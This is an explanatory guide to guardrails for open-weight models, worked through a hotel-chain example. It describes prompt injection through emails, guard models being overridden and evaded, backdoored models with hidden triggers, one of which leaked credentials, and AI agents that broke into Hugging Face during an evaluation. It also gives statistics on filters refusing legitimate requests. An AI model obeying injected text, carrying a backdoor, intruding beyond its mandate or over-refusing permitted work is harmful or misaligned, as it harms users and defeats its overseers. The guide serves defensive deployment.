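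A guard model's written reasoning can help staff find ambiguous rules in the policy, but it is weak evidence of why the model reached its verdict. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) warns that the reasoning can include invented content that doesn't reflect the policy. IBM Research's *Granite Guardian 4.1 8B* gives a similar warning about its own guard model. Employees who review a blocked message should therefore read the message itself.

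Attackers can also target the guard model. The deployer's policy goes into gpt-oss-safeguard's system message, and the text to be labelled goes into the user message, where a hostile user can include instructions. When OpenAI tested whether users could override a system message, the smaller safeguard model failed 49% of the time, compared with 36% for the ordinary gpt-oss-20b. These tests used the model as a chatbot, which OpenAI advises against, and didn't measure whether an attacker could change a label. The results are still a good reason for a deployer to test whether instructions in the text can change its label. If the guard model's reply doesn't contain a valid label, the software should hold the text back.

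### Comparing guard models

The table compares recent guard models from six publishers. The last column shows whether each guard model can label an answer token by token as the main model writes it.

| Guard model | What it checks | Categories | Languages | Size (parameters) | Licence | Token by token? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | Text and several images | 14 hazards | English and seven others | 12 billion | Llama 4 Community License | No |
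| ShieldGemma 2 | Images | 3 harm types | English | 4 billion | Gemma terms | No |
| Qwen3Guard | Text | 9, including jailbreaks in prompts | 119 languages and dialects | 0.6, 4 or 8 billion | Apache 2.0 | Yes, in the Stream version |
| Granite Guardian 4.1 | Text, retrieved documents and tool calls | 10 built-in criteria, or the deployer's own | English | 8 billion | Apache 2.0 | No |
| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety | Text and one image | NVIDIA's standard list, or the deployer's own policy | 12 | 4 billion | OpenMDW 1.1 and Gemma terms | No |
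| gpt-oss-safeguard | Text | The deployer's own policy | No list for labelling | About 21 or 117 billion | Apache 2.0 | No |

Google and NVIDIA also offer text-only guard models. Google's *ShieldGemma* page lists the original ShieldGemma in sizes from 2 to 27 billion parameters. NVIDIA's *llama-3.1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3 Overview* describes a model that covers 23 categories and nine languages.

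Language coverage may rule out several of the options for an international hotel chain. IBM Research trained and tested Granite Guardian only on English. Qwen3Guard lists by far the most languages, but Chinese and English make up almost half of its training data, and all the languages outside the top thirteen together make up less than 6%. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard in 14 languages, but on general knowledge questions in a chat setting, so the results don't show how well it applies a policy to a message in Arabic. The chain would have to test its guard model in each language its guests use.

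Licence terms apply to guard models too. Meta bars EU companies from using its multimodal models. Llama Guard 4 handles images, so a hotel chain based in Madrid probably cannot use it. Nemotron 3.5 is a fine-tuned version of Google's Gemma 3, so a company that deploys it must also avoid the uses Google prohibits.

Some of the guard models check for more than harmful content. Granite Guardian can compare an answer with the documents that the main model received. In one of IBM Research's examples, it flags an answer that dates a film's first showing to 24 December 1922, which the source document gives as the birth date of the man who showed it. The same check could catch an invented refund rule if the guard model receives the right page. Qwen3Guard reports whether an answer is a refusal, which would help the hotel chain count how often its assistant refuses guests' requests. The Qwen team also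 trained it on the reasoning of models such as DeepSeek-R1, so a deployer could use it to monitor reasoning that users don't see.

Shared training can also give a guard model the same blind spots as the model it checks. gpt-oss-safeguard was built from gpt-oss, and Qwen models labelled training data for Qwen3Guard. NVIDIA also used Qwen models to write some of Nemotron 3.5's training examples and to label others. A company that runs Qwen behind NVIDIA's guard model can measure the overlap by giving both models the same harmful requests and counting those that the guard model misses and Qwen also answers.

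### What a guardrail framework adds

A guard model only returns a label. Other software has to send it the right text, act on the label and record what happened. A company can write this software itself or use a framework such as NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's open-source toolkit. With the toolkit, the deployer writes a configuration that attaches checks, called rails, to five points: the user's input, the course of the dialogue, retrieved passages, tool use and the model's output. The hotel chain could use it to run one guard model on incoming messages and another on answers, and to give a fixed reply whenever a guest asks for legal advice.

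Dialogue rails and some guard models can keep an assistant on topic. NVIDIA's *nemotron-content-safety-reasoning-4b* (2026) gives the example of a customer service bot that shouldn't make casual conversation. Staying on topic also helps with safety, since a hotel assistant that discusses only hotels has fewer chances to give bad medical advice. According to NVIDIA's *Deploy Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B*, a deployer can run the Nemotron guard model with its reasoning off for speed, or on for complex or unfamiliar policies.

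SecurityWeek's *Meta Releases Llama AI Open Source Protection Tools* reports that Meta's LlamaFirewall also coordinates several guard models. ROOST's Osprey instead starts with simple rules, such as keywords and message counts, to handle clear cases, and can call gpt-oss-safeguard only for ambiguous ones. Its log records which rule called the guard model, which part of the policy applied and the guard model's stated reason.

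A framework makes it easier to apply checks consistently and to replace one guard model with another, but it doesn't make the checks more accurate. It protects only the requests that pass through it. If a developer at the hotel chain connects a new app directly to the model server, the app's users get no guardrails. The server should therefore accept connections only from the guarded system.

### Limiting what an agent can do

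An agent is a system in which a model uses tools over several steps to complete a task. It can delete files, send email or spend money. Text filters are a poor defence against harmful actions by an agent because these are often worded like ordinary ones. For example, "Refund booking 4471 to the card ending 0932" looks routine, but it is theft if the card doesn't belong to the guest who paid. A guard model that receives only this sentence can't check whose card it is, but the payment system can look it up.

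Prompt injection makes the problem worse. Suppose the hotel chain uses an agent to sort its email, and an attacker sends a message with hidden instructions to forward recent invoices to an outside address. Meta offers a separate model, Llama Prompt Guard 2, to detect such attacks, but a deployer should assume that some will get through. The damage then depends on what the agent can do. An agent that can read invoices and email anyone would send the invoices to the attacker, but if it can only save drafts, nothing is sent unless an employee approves it.

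The simplest limit is to give the model only the tools that its task requires. Those tools should be narrow. If a hotel's refund tool accepts any amount and account number, the model can refund the wrong amount or send the money to the wrong account. A better tool accepts only a booking number and gets the amount and the card from the hotel's records.

An agent also needs credentials, the keys and passwords that give it access to other systems. If a hotel chain's booking tool uses an administrator's key, a guest who persuades the model to ignore its rules can reach every booking in the chain. A key that works only for that guest's account gives them nothing they couldn't already get by logging in. The key should expire soon after the task and stay in the tool's software, outside the prompt, so that the model never sees it and can't leak it.

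A person should approve any action that can't be reversed. The hotel can let an agent cancel a booking if staff can restore it the next day, but a bank transfer should need approval. The approval screen should take the amount and recipient directly from the tool call, because a model that has followed a hidden instruction may also write a misleading summary of the action. If employees have to approve every small step, they will start clicking "yes" without reading, so the system should require approval only for actions that matter.

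Guard models can still help catch accidental errors. Granite Guardian compares a tool call with the user's request and the tool's definition. In IBM Research's example, the user asks for comments on a video, and the model puts the video's number in a field that the tool doesn't have. The guard model flags the call before any software tries to run it. This check doesn't establish whether the user is allowed to make the request, so it can't replace permissions.

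### Keeping documents apart from instructions

A language model receives its instructions and the documents it works on as one sequence of text, so it can treat part of a document as an instruction. Labeling the parts of that sequence reduces the risk. The harmony format gives tool results the lowest rank, so a company that runs gpt-oss should pass in emails and web pages as tool results and never paste them into the system message. But the model may still follow an instruction in a tool result.

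A stronger method divides the work between two models. In the hotel's email system, a reader model with no tools receives the email and fills in a form with fixed fields, such as the booking number, the requested date and a type of request chosen from a list. Ordinary software checks that the date is valid and that the booking belongs to the sender. A planning model, which can use tools, then receives the completed form but not the email. An instruction to forward invoices doesn't fit any of the fields, so it never reaches a model that could carry it out.

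With this method, an attacker can still trick the reader model into entering a false date, so the tools need the same restrictions as before. The method also suits only tasks where the information fits in a form. If the planning model needs a free-text summary of a complaint, that summary can contain a hidden instruction.

Software can also track where each piece of text came from and apply rules based on its origin. *ROPE* (2026) names this approach to prompt injection in its full title, "Routed Origin Policy Enforcement". The hotel chain might require, for example, that payment account numbers come from its own records and never from an incoming email. This rule is easy to enforce when software copies the number directly from a record, but harder when a model has read several sources and written the number itself, because the software then has to work out which source the model used.

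### Choosing controls for three products

The hotel chain would need quite different controls for each of three products built on open-weight models: a tool that summarises contracts for employees, the public support chatbot, and an agent that edits the website's code.

| | Contract summariser | Support chatbot | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main dangers | Errors, omissions, confidential text reaching the wrong employee | Bad advice, other guests' data, wrong refunds | Destructive commands, stolen credentials, faulty code |
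| Access | Staff login; only documents that the employee may open | Login for anything about a booking; rate limits | Its own account; one code repository; no customer data |
| Input check | Scan for hidden instructions | Guard model with standard hazards and the hotel's own policy | Scan for hidden instructions in web pages and outside code |
| Tools | None | Booking lookup; refunds up to a limit, to the original card | Isolated machine; approved network addresses only |
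| Output check | Comparison with the contract | Guard model; comparison with the hotel's rules | Automated tests and a security scan |
| What a person decides | Anything that depends on a contract's exact terms | Large refunds, emergencies, unclear cases | Whether the code goes live |

The summariser needs the least protection against misuse, because its users are employees and it can't take any action. A general harm filter could even block legitimate work, such as the summary of a legal settlement over an assault. Accuracy is a greater concern. A groundedness check like Granite Guardian's can flag claims that the contract doesn't support, but it may miss omissions, such as a penalty clause left out of the summary. Employees should therefore read the relevant clauses before acting on a contract. The summariser should also display plain text without active links or images, so that a hidden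 instruction in a supplier's contract can't lead an employee to a malicious website.

The chatbot needs the widest range of controls because anyone can use it, including children. OpenAI has published teen safety policies for gpt-oss-safeguard on subjects such as dangerous challenges, harmful body ideals and age-restricted goods. The hotel chain could start from these, but would have to adapt the policy on age-restricted goods so that the chatbot can still tell an adult when the bar opens. IBM offers a 38-million-parameter model that needs very little compute to check every message, but it recognises only hate, abuse and profanity. IBM suggests its larger Guardian models for monitoring and spot checks, where some delay is acceptable.

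Content filters matter least for the coding agent, because a command that deletes a database is identical whether the database holds test data or every reservation for next summer. Llama Guard 4 has a category for abuse of code-running tools, which covers attempts to overload a system or break out of an isolated environment. The chain can protect its reservations by giving the agent no credentials for the live database, so that a command to delete it fails regardless of what prompted it.

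The controls should change when a product gains new abilities. If the chain lets the summariser email its summaries to suppliers, a hidden instruction in one contract could make it send confidential text from another contract to an outside address. The summariser would then need the same recipient limits and approval step as the email agent, even though the model and its users haven't changed.

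## How well do guardrails work, and what do they cost?

The hotel chain's public chatbot relies on a guard model more than its contract summariser or coding agent does. Before adding one, the chain needs to know the guard model's detection rate (the share of harmful items it flags) and its false positive rate (the share of harmless items it flags). Either rate means little alone, because a filter could detect every harmful message by blocking everything, or avoid false positives by blocking nothing.

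### The same model with and without a filter

In a paper published in Nature in September 2025, DeepSeek rated the safety of its R1 model without an external filter as moderate, about level with the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. It rated the model safer when an external risk-control system filtered the conversations. The lower rating applies to a downloaded copy with no added filter.

Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, published exact counts for a similar comparison. They put a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model behind Jev, a decision model that returns a probability instead of text. They tested 720 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones, many of which sound alarming.

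| Set-up | Harmful prompts answered | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 73.2% | 1.2% |
| Filter blocks any prompt that scores 0.5 or more | 2.4% | 10.8% |
| Filter blocks prompts from 0.9, and checks the answer if the prompt scores between 0.3 and 0.9 | 5.6% | 4.0% |

The simple filter stopped nearly all the harmful answers, but the number of harmless prompts refused rose from 3 to 27, including "What is suicide?" The set-up in the last row let the model answer that question because the answer itself got a low score, but it still blocked a question about choke holds in judo. One of the researchers read the 13 answers that the second check had blocked and found six to be safe.

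The results depended heavily on the choice of test prompts. With the simple filter, the model answered 0.4% of the harmful prompts from one public dataset and 7.5% of those from another. A hotel would probably see lower refusal rates for harmless prompts than the test did, because the test included questions about subjects such as choke holds, which guests rarely ask about.

A filter adds less when the model already refuses reliably. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,100 dangerous medical requests. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave unsafe answers to 1.6% of them without a filter and 0.1% with Llama Guard 3 1B as a filter. A medical derivative of Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe answers to 61.2%, so a filter would have far more unsafe answers to block.

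The filter also made Llama's replies less useful. Li and colleagues scored how often replies avoided dangerous detail and still gave sound guidance, such as advice to call a doctor. The score fell from 96.2 to 1.3 out of 100 with the filter, because it replaced Llama's own, more helpful refusals with a fixed one. A deployer can avoid some of this loss by writing better fixed replies, such as one that gives a crisis line in response to messages about self-harm.

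In a rough comparison of newer models on the same test, GPT-5.3 gave unsafe answers 0.2% of the time, GPT-5.5 4.1%, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 7.8% and Grok-4.3 8.7%. Li and colleagues reached these models through hosted services, which may run their own filters, so the figures, unlike those in DeepSeek's comparison, don't separate the model's own safety from the effect of any filters.

### Comparing guard models

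Li and colleagues also measured four filters separately, using the dangerous requests and 1,000 harmless medical exam questions. The percentages below come from their counts because their published detection rates for Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma are slightly higher than the counts support.

| Filter | Dangerous requests flagged | Harmless questions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 98.6% | 7.4% |
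| Granite Guardian 3.2 3B | 96.6% | 3.8% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 94.9% | 5.3% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 46.0% | 0.2% |

A clinic that chose a guardrail by detection rate alone would pick Llama Guard, which would block one in 14 legitimate clinical questions. One of the blocked questions asked which drugs relieve breathing distress in dying patients.

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) found much lower detection rates in a broader test. It ran guard models and ordinary chat models on the same items, about 200 from each of seven public datasets, roughly half of them harmful. Llama Guard 3 8B missed 34.5% of the harmful items and ShieldGemma 9B missed 50.2%. Hu attributes many of ShieldGemma's misses to its policy, which covers only four types of harm.

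Ordinary chat models can also label text, but their mistakes differ widely from model to model. In Hu's test, Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of harmless items, while OLMo-2-7B missed 54% of harmful ones. The closed gpt-5.4-mini did better, flagging 9.7% of harmless items and missing 19.4% of harmful ones. Each of the four guard models Hu tested flagged a smaller share of harmless items than the chat models did on average (33%).

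ShieldGemma detected 95% of harmful items in one study and 50% in the other, but the studies used different sizes of the model and different test items. In *TRACE* (2026), which compared 18 guard models, the ShieldGemma family tended to flag too much, while Llama Guard 4 and WildGuard tended to miss harmful text. A company can use such comparisons to shortlist models, but it can't assume that the ranking will hold for its own traffic.

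Some comparisons also come from organisations with a product in the test. *Benchmarking AI decision models against traditional guardrails* (Cyril, 2026), written for Red Hat, compares the safety, cost and delay of Jev with those of guardrails that Red Hat sells. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) reports that an untuned decision model wrongly flagged 85 of 238 harmless items, while its own calibrated system flagged one. This is good evidence that calibration helps. But with so few harmless items, the system's actual false positive rate could still be above 2%, which would mean many false alarms in a busy product.

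### Misses that matter most

A guard model adds no protection when it flags a request that the main model would have refused anyway. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) therefore measured detection separately for requests that the main model answers. The study wrote each of 647 harmful requests in three versions with the same aim, from blunt to indirect. Google's Gemma 4 31B answered 12 of the blunt versions and 340 of the indirect ones.

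Karne set each guard model's threshold so that it flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from real users. The table shows the share of harmful requests that each guard model flagged at that threshold.

| Guard model | Blunt requests | Indirect requests | Indirect requests that Gemma answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 94% | 15% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 99% | 40% | 26% |
| WildGuard 7B | 99% | 54% | 47% |
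| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 76% | 59% | 55% |

gpt-oss-safeguard caught the most requests that would otherwise have got a harmful answer, but a test with only blunt requests would rank it last. Indirect requests could still get harmful answers from Gemma. For 86% of the requests that Gemma refused when blunt but answered when indirect, two automated graders both rated at least one answer harmful when judged against the original request.

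Combining monitors did little to close the gap. Karne tested all 21 pairs of seven monitors, some of which read the main model's internal numbers instead of the text. When a pair flagged every request that either monitor flagged, and the combined false positive rate was held at 1%, no pair beat the best single monitor. The monitors and the main model tended to fail on the same requests because they all treated plain wording as a sign of harm.

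Training can reduce this weakness. Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on harmful and harmless requests, each written at several levels of directness. This raised its detection of the requests that Gemma answered from 24% to 89%. Adding harmless examples from a public test of excessive refusals undid the improvement on other test sets, though it seems an obvious way to reduce false positives.

Deliberate evasion can weaken a guard model further. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) found that under two kinds of evasion, one guard model produced either none of a guarded system's refusals or 41% to 45% of them. The main model produced the rest. Deployers should count each model's refusals separately, because the total alone could suggest that a guard model works when it is contributing nothing.

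### Other languages, long conversations and new policies

Guard models usually do best in English. The 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard scored 97.3 out of 100 on the English part of *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a test built around African languages and cultures. But high English scores did not carry over to languages with little training data.

*Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (2026) compared the labels of two guard models with human judgements of 50 answers in each of four languages. The Qwen guard model's labels matched the human judgements for all the Korean answers, 86% of the Bengali and Telugu ones and 70% of the Swahili ones. The Gemma guard model's agreement rate ranged from 88% for Korean to 64% for Swahili. The samples are small, and the human judges read Korean translations, so some of the disagreement may come from translation errors.

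The main model's own refusals don't always follow the same pattern. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) found that safeguards tended to be slightly weaker in other languages than in English, with jailbreak protection the weakest. But in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026), 22 of 61 configurations of closed models were more vulnerable in English than in languages with little training data. So a hotel chain can't estimate a detection rate for Swahili by subtracting a standard amount from the English rate.

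Researchers have studied long conversations less. Hu tested only single exchanges in English, and Li and colleagues left longer medical conversations to future work. Their detection rates don't show how often a guard model would catch a request spread over several messages.

False positives can also build up over a conversation. If a guard model wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages and its mistakes are independent, about 18% of harmless 20-message conversations will have at least one false flag (1 − 0.99^20). In practice the mistakes will cluster because messages in one conversation share a subject, so a guest asking about a severe allergy might get several refusals in a row while most guests get none.

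Guard models also often misapply written policies. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard by giving it several policies at once and counting a text as correct only if the model applied every policy correctly. The larger model did so for 46.3% of texts and the smaller one for 43.6%, compared with 43.2% for OpenAI's closed gpt-5-thinking and 32.5% for the ordinary gpt-oss-120b.

These scores understate the model's accuracy on individual policies, because an answer counts as correct only if it is right on every policy. A model that was right 86% of the time on each of five policies, independently, would get all five right only 47% of the time. On two public moderation datasets, the two sizes of gpt-oss-safeguard scored almost the same, so a company short of computing power loses little accuracy on such material by choosing the smaller one. But OpenAI used or adapted its own policies in all these tests,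 so they provide no direct evidence of how well the model would apply another organization's policy, such as a hotel's rule about guests' room numbers.

Small changes to a chat model's instructions can also change whether it flags too much or too little. Hu tested four models on three datasets. Rewording the policy left this tendency unchanged in 11 of the 12 cases, but swapping the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag" reversed it in four cases. A deployer that edits a policy or its output format should therefore measure the error rates again.

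### Why most flags can be wrong

Even a good guard model can produce mostly false alarms when harmful requests are rare. Suppose the hotel's chatbot gets 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. A guard model that catches 90% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones would flag 900 harmful requests and 9,990 harmless ones.

> Harmful requests flagged: 90% of 1,000 = 900
>
> Harmless requests flagged: 1% of 999,000 = 9,990
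>
> Share of flags that are right: 900 ÷ (900 + 9,990) ≈ 8%

About eleven out of twelve flags are wrong, although the guard model labels 99% of harmless requests correctly. Harmless requests are so much more common that the 1% it wrongly flags far outnumber the 90% of harmful requests it catches. On a test set with equal numbers of each, 99% of its flags would be right. A vendor can truthfully advertise that figure, but it won't hold for the requests the hotel actually receives.

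Now suppose a slower, more careful check reviews only the flagged requests, keeping 95% of the correct flags and 10% of the false ones.

> Harmful requests still flagged: 95% of 900 = 855
>
> Harmless requests still flagged: 10% of 9,990 = 999
>
> Share of flags that are right: 855 ÷ (855 + 999) ≈ 46%

The chatbot now refuses 999 legitimate requests instead of 9,990, but it misses 145 harmful requests instead of 100 because the second check wrongly clears 45.

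Karne tested pairs of monitors in which either one could flag a request, in the hope of missing fewer harmful requests. In this arrangement, both checks must flag a request, which removes false alarms. The benefit depends on the second check making different mistakes from the first. If both react to the word "kill", they will both flag a guest's question about how to kill bedbugs.

The 90% detection rate is also an overestimate for some kinds of request. At the same false positive rate, Qwen3Guard flagged 40% of Karne's indirect requests. If all 1,000 harmful requests were indirect like these, the guard model would catch 400 of them, and fewer than 4% of the requests it flagged would be harmful.

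### Choosing a threshold

Saha (2026) warns in *How To Use Decision Models for Evals* that people often leave a decision model's threshold at the default of 0.50 without checking whether it suits their task.

When the hotel chain tests thresholds on a labelled sample of its own traffic, it should add harmful examples, because few will turn up by chance. The results might look like this, with invented rates applied to the same million requests.

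| Threshold | Detection rate | False positive rate | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests flagged | Total cost if one miss is as bad as 200 false flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 80% | 0.2% | 200 | 1,998 | 41,998 |
| 0.7 | 90% | 1% | 100 | 9,990 | 29,990 |
| 0.5 | 95% | 4% | 50 | 39,960 | 49,960 |

The last column follows a formula that Hu uses to compare moderation models. It multiplies the number of misses by how bad a miss is relative to a false flag, then adds the number of false flags. If a miss is 200 times as bad, the chain should choose a threshold of 0.7. Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.7 adds about 80 false flags for each extra harmful request caught, and lowering it again to 0.5 adds about 600. The 0.7 threshold is therefore the best of the three for any ratio between about 80 and 600, so the chain doesn't need an exact one.

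The ratio should vary with the type of harm. Missing a message from a guest who may be suicidal could be disastrous, while a false flag might only mean that an employee reads the message, so the chain should accept many false flags. For mild insults, it should accept very few. The best threshold also depends on what happens after a flag, because an unnecessary review annoys a guest less than an unnecessary refusal.

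The company should then check its choice on labelled examples it didn't use when choosing. Cognetti and Krishnamachari found settings that improved results on their main data but didn't consistently improve them on examples they had set aside. Changing the threshold can't fix a guard model that gives harmful requests low scores. When Karne raised the permitted false positive rate to 10%, the guard models still missed more than a third of the requests that Gemma refused when they were worded bluntly but answered when they were worded more softly.

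### Delay, computing and staff time

*RealGuard* (2026) introduces a guard model of the same name and compares its speed with that of other guard models. The scores below are F1 scores out of 100 for incoming requests. F1 combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct.

| Guard model | F1 | Delay per check (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 68.8 | 29 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 65.5 | 62 |
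| RealGuard 8B | 82.8 | 57 |
| Roblox Guard 1.0 | 79.9 | 244 |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 81.0 | 792 |

Most of GuardReasoner's delay comes from writing out its reasoning before it gives a label. Guests would hardly notice a delay of 29 milliseconds, but they might notice one of nearly 800, especially if the chatbot checks both the question and the answer. The exact times will differ on other hardware. RealGuard's developers ran the comparison, so their model's lead needs outside confirmation.

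Running a slow guard model only on requests that a faster check has flagged avoids most of this delay. In the base-rate example, the fast check flags about 1.1% of requests. If it takes 29 milliseconds and the slow one takes 792, the average wait is about 38 milliseconds, although flagged requests wait 821.

OpenAI sometimes runs its internal policy-reading model in the background instead, so that users don't have to wait, and intervenes if the model finds something unsafe. This works for a conversation that staff can interrupt, but not for a tool call that sends money.

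Each check also uses computing power. *Quantifying the Safety Tax*, by the developer zihaoliu, reports a small test in which a chatbot used an average of 1,084 tokens per request with NeMo Guardrails and 656 without it, an increase of 65%. The added delay was negligible. The extra tokens went to checking both the question and the answer. A company that runs its own models needs more hardware or electricity to process them, or has less capacity for other users.

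Staff time can easily cost more. If an employee needs two minutes to review a flag, the 10,890 flags from the first check take 363 hours, while the 1,854 left after the second take about 62. The second check saves about 300 hours but lets through 45 more harmful requests. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm those 45 requests could cause.

Sending uncertain cases to human reviewers works only if the guard model is less confident about the items it gets wrong. Hu tested this by removing the half of the items on which each model was least confident, as if staff had reviewed them. For Qwen2.5-32B, the error rate fell from 13.6% on all items to 4.4% on the remaining half. For OLMo-2-7B, the error rate on the remaining half was still about 25%.

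The effect of refusing legitimate requests is harder to measure, because many people simply leave. Each layer of protection can add to these refusals. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), an unprotected model refused 8 of 100 harmless test prompts. Adding an 8-billion-parameter guard model raised that to 26. When the study combined the refusals of six other safeguards, 56 of the prompts had been refused by at least one. Hotel guests' questions are easier than these test prompts, but the chain should still check that each added filter prevents enough harm to justify the legitimate requests it refuses.

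### When filters blocked the investigators

An average false positive rate can hide the fact that a guardrail blocks almost all of one group's legitimate work. Hugging Face ran into this problem in July 2026, when an autonomous AI agent broke into part of its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how its security team tried to analyse the attacker's log of more than 17,000 events.

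The team first sent the material to leading hosted models, which *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. The providers' guardrails blocked the requests because the material contained real attack commands and malicious code, and the filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, on its own servers. The team used it to reconstruct the timeline and identify the stolen credentials in hours, work that usually takes days. During the analysis, neither the attack data nor the credentials left the company's systems. Hugging Face didn't know at the time which model had powered the attack. OpenAI later found that its own agents had carried it out during a security evaluation.

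The providers' filters may have suited their customers as a whole, since requests full of attack code are rare and many of the people who send them may well mean harm. But nearly every request from an incident response team is full of attack code, so a filter that wrongly blocks 1% of ordinary traffic could block almost all of the team's work.

A company that runs its own model can make an exception for such a team without weakening the filter for everyone else. The hotel chain could give its security staff a separate route to the model, with their own logins, full logging and no cyberattack filter, while the public chatbot keeps its usual checks. Hugging Face advises other companies to choose and vet a capable model to run on their own servers before an incident. It also says its experience is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

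## What should a deployer check before launch and monitor afterwards?

The vetting that Hugging Face advises for a downloaded model starts before anyone prompts it. The file may not be the model its name suggests, or someone may have altered it. Test results mean little until the company knows which file it tested. After launch, the company has to keep checking because guests, documents and attackers change even though the weights don't.

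In October 2026, Microsoft and NVIDIA published *Risk Management for Open-Weight Models in Enterprise*, a guide for companies that deploy open-weight models. The guide sorts the risks into five categories and 30 more specific types, according to *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (Markovic, 2026).

### Five categories of risk

The categories are cybersecurity, data protection, content, human and AI interaction, and bias. For the hotel chain, they might cover a hijacked booking agent, a leaked room number, dangerous medical advice, a guest who relies on a refund rule the assistant invented, and an assistant that treats guests differently because of their names. A company that worries mainly about offensive answers could easily overlook the other four categories.

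In *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*, Scovetta (2026) announced the paper for Microsoft and described it as a shared set of risk definitions, evaluations and controls. Scovetta wants companies to start from the intended use, work out what could go wrong in that use, and then decide what evidence and controls they need.

NVIDIA followed the guidance with Model Risk Bench, a set of tools. According to IT之家's *助力AI管控* (2026), a company can use it to find a model's weaknesses, train the model further to reduce them, and retest it. Cisco contributed tools for code security, tool calls, personal data, content safety and tracing where a model came from. Some of the 30 risks had no public test, according to Scale AI's *Scale and NVIDIA Make Open Models Mission-Ready* (2026), so Scale built new ones. A deployer may still have to write some tests itself.

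NVIDIA and Microsoft, which published the guidance, both profit when companies adopt open-weight models. NVIDIA makes the chips that run them and publishes its own Nemotron models, which Microsoft offers on its cloud platform. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that both companies also signed a July 2026 industry letter backing open-weight AI. Their statement that openness alone doesn't determine a system's risk is reasonable for a company's own product, but it also suits their business and has little bearing on people who misuse the weights on their own machines. The advice on checking files is easier to trust because anyone can verify the reasoning.

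### What a hash and a signature prove

Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies to establish a model's provenance before testing its behavior. Their reason, quoted by Markovic, is that "no volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves." For example, a model that answers 300 questions the way Llama does could still be an altered copy of Llama.

A hash is a short string that a program calculates from a file. SHA-256, a common method, gives 64 characters, and changing a single weight gives a completely different string. If the hash of the hotel chain's download matches the one on the publisher's page, the chain almost certainly has the file the publisher hashed. But an attacker who can replace the file on a download page can often replace the hash beside it too.

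A digital signature deals with that problem. The publisher signs the file's hash with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An attacker can calculate a hash for an altered file but can't sign it without the secret key. The deployer still needs a good reason to believe that the public key belongs to the publisher, so they should get the key from somewhere other than the download page.

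A matching hash shows that two files are identical, and a valid signature shows that someone with the secret key approved the file. Neither check shows that the model is safe. A publisher can sign a model that has weak refusals, or one that learned a hidden behaviour from training data nobody inspected.

Many models come without a signature. Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend recording the integrity of an unsigned model as an open risk, which is better than treating a familiar name as proof. A deployer can reduce the risk by downloading the model from the publisher's own account and comparing its hash with one from an independent source.

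Compressed copies need extra care because rounding the weights produces a new file that the original's hash and signature don't cover. The hotel chain can verify the original and compress it in-house, or it can trust whoever made the copy. Compressing in-house takes some computing time, but it avoids the risk of downloading an uncensored version by mistake.

The deployer should check everything that comes with the weights, including the settings and the template that formats messages. Some older file formats can run code when a program loads them, so the deployer should choose a format that stores only data, such as safetensors. It should also record the hashes of the files it tests and compare them each time the server starts, to avoid launching a different version from the one it tested.

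A company that rents an open-weight model can't check the model file. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes software that lets a customer verify which model answered a prompt. Its overhead of 70 to 95 times is far too high for a busy chatbot, so for now most customers have to rely on the host's word and their contract with the host.

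### Why tests can miss a backdoor

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when the input contains a particular trigger. Without the trigger, the model can behave normally and do well on every safety test.

The security company ProjectDiscovery built a small backdoored model in 2026 from an open base model, a public dataset and a rented graphics processor, Markovic reports. When the researchers ran it inside OpenAI's coding tool Codex CLI, the model handed over a project's credentials once it encountered its trigger. In a separate study, Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a lasting backdoor through small changes to a memory component that some newer models contain. These demonstrations show that building a backdoor takes fairly ordinary resources, but not how many models in circulation have one.

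More testing is a poor way to find a backdoor trigger. If the trigger is a sequence of three words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 125 trillion possible sequences, and each test prompt tries one.

> Possible sequences: 50,000 × 50,000 × 50,000 = 1.25 × 10^14
>
> Time to try them all at 1,000 a second: about 4,000 years

A tester who knows something about the likely trigger can search for it far more efficiently, but a company that downloads a stranger's model usually knows nothing about the trigger. The hotel chain's 300 harmful prompts would almost certainly miss it.

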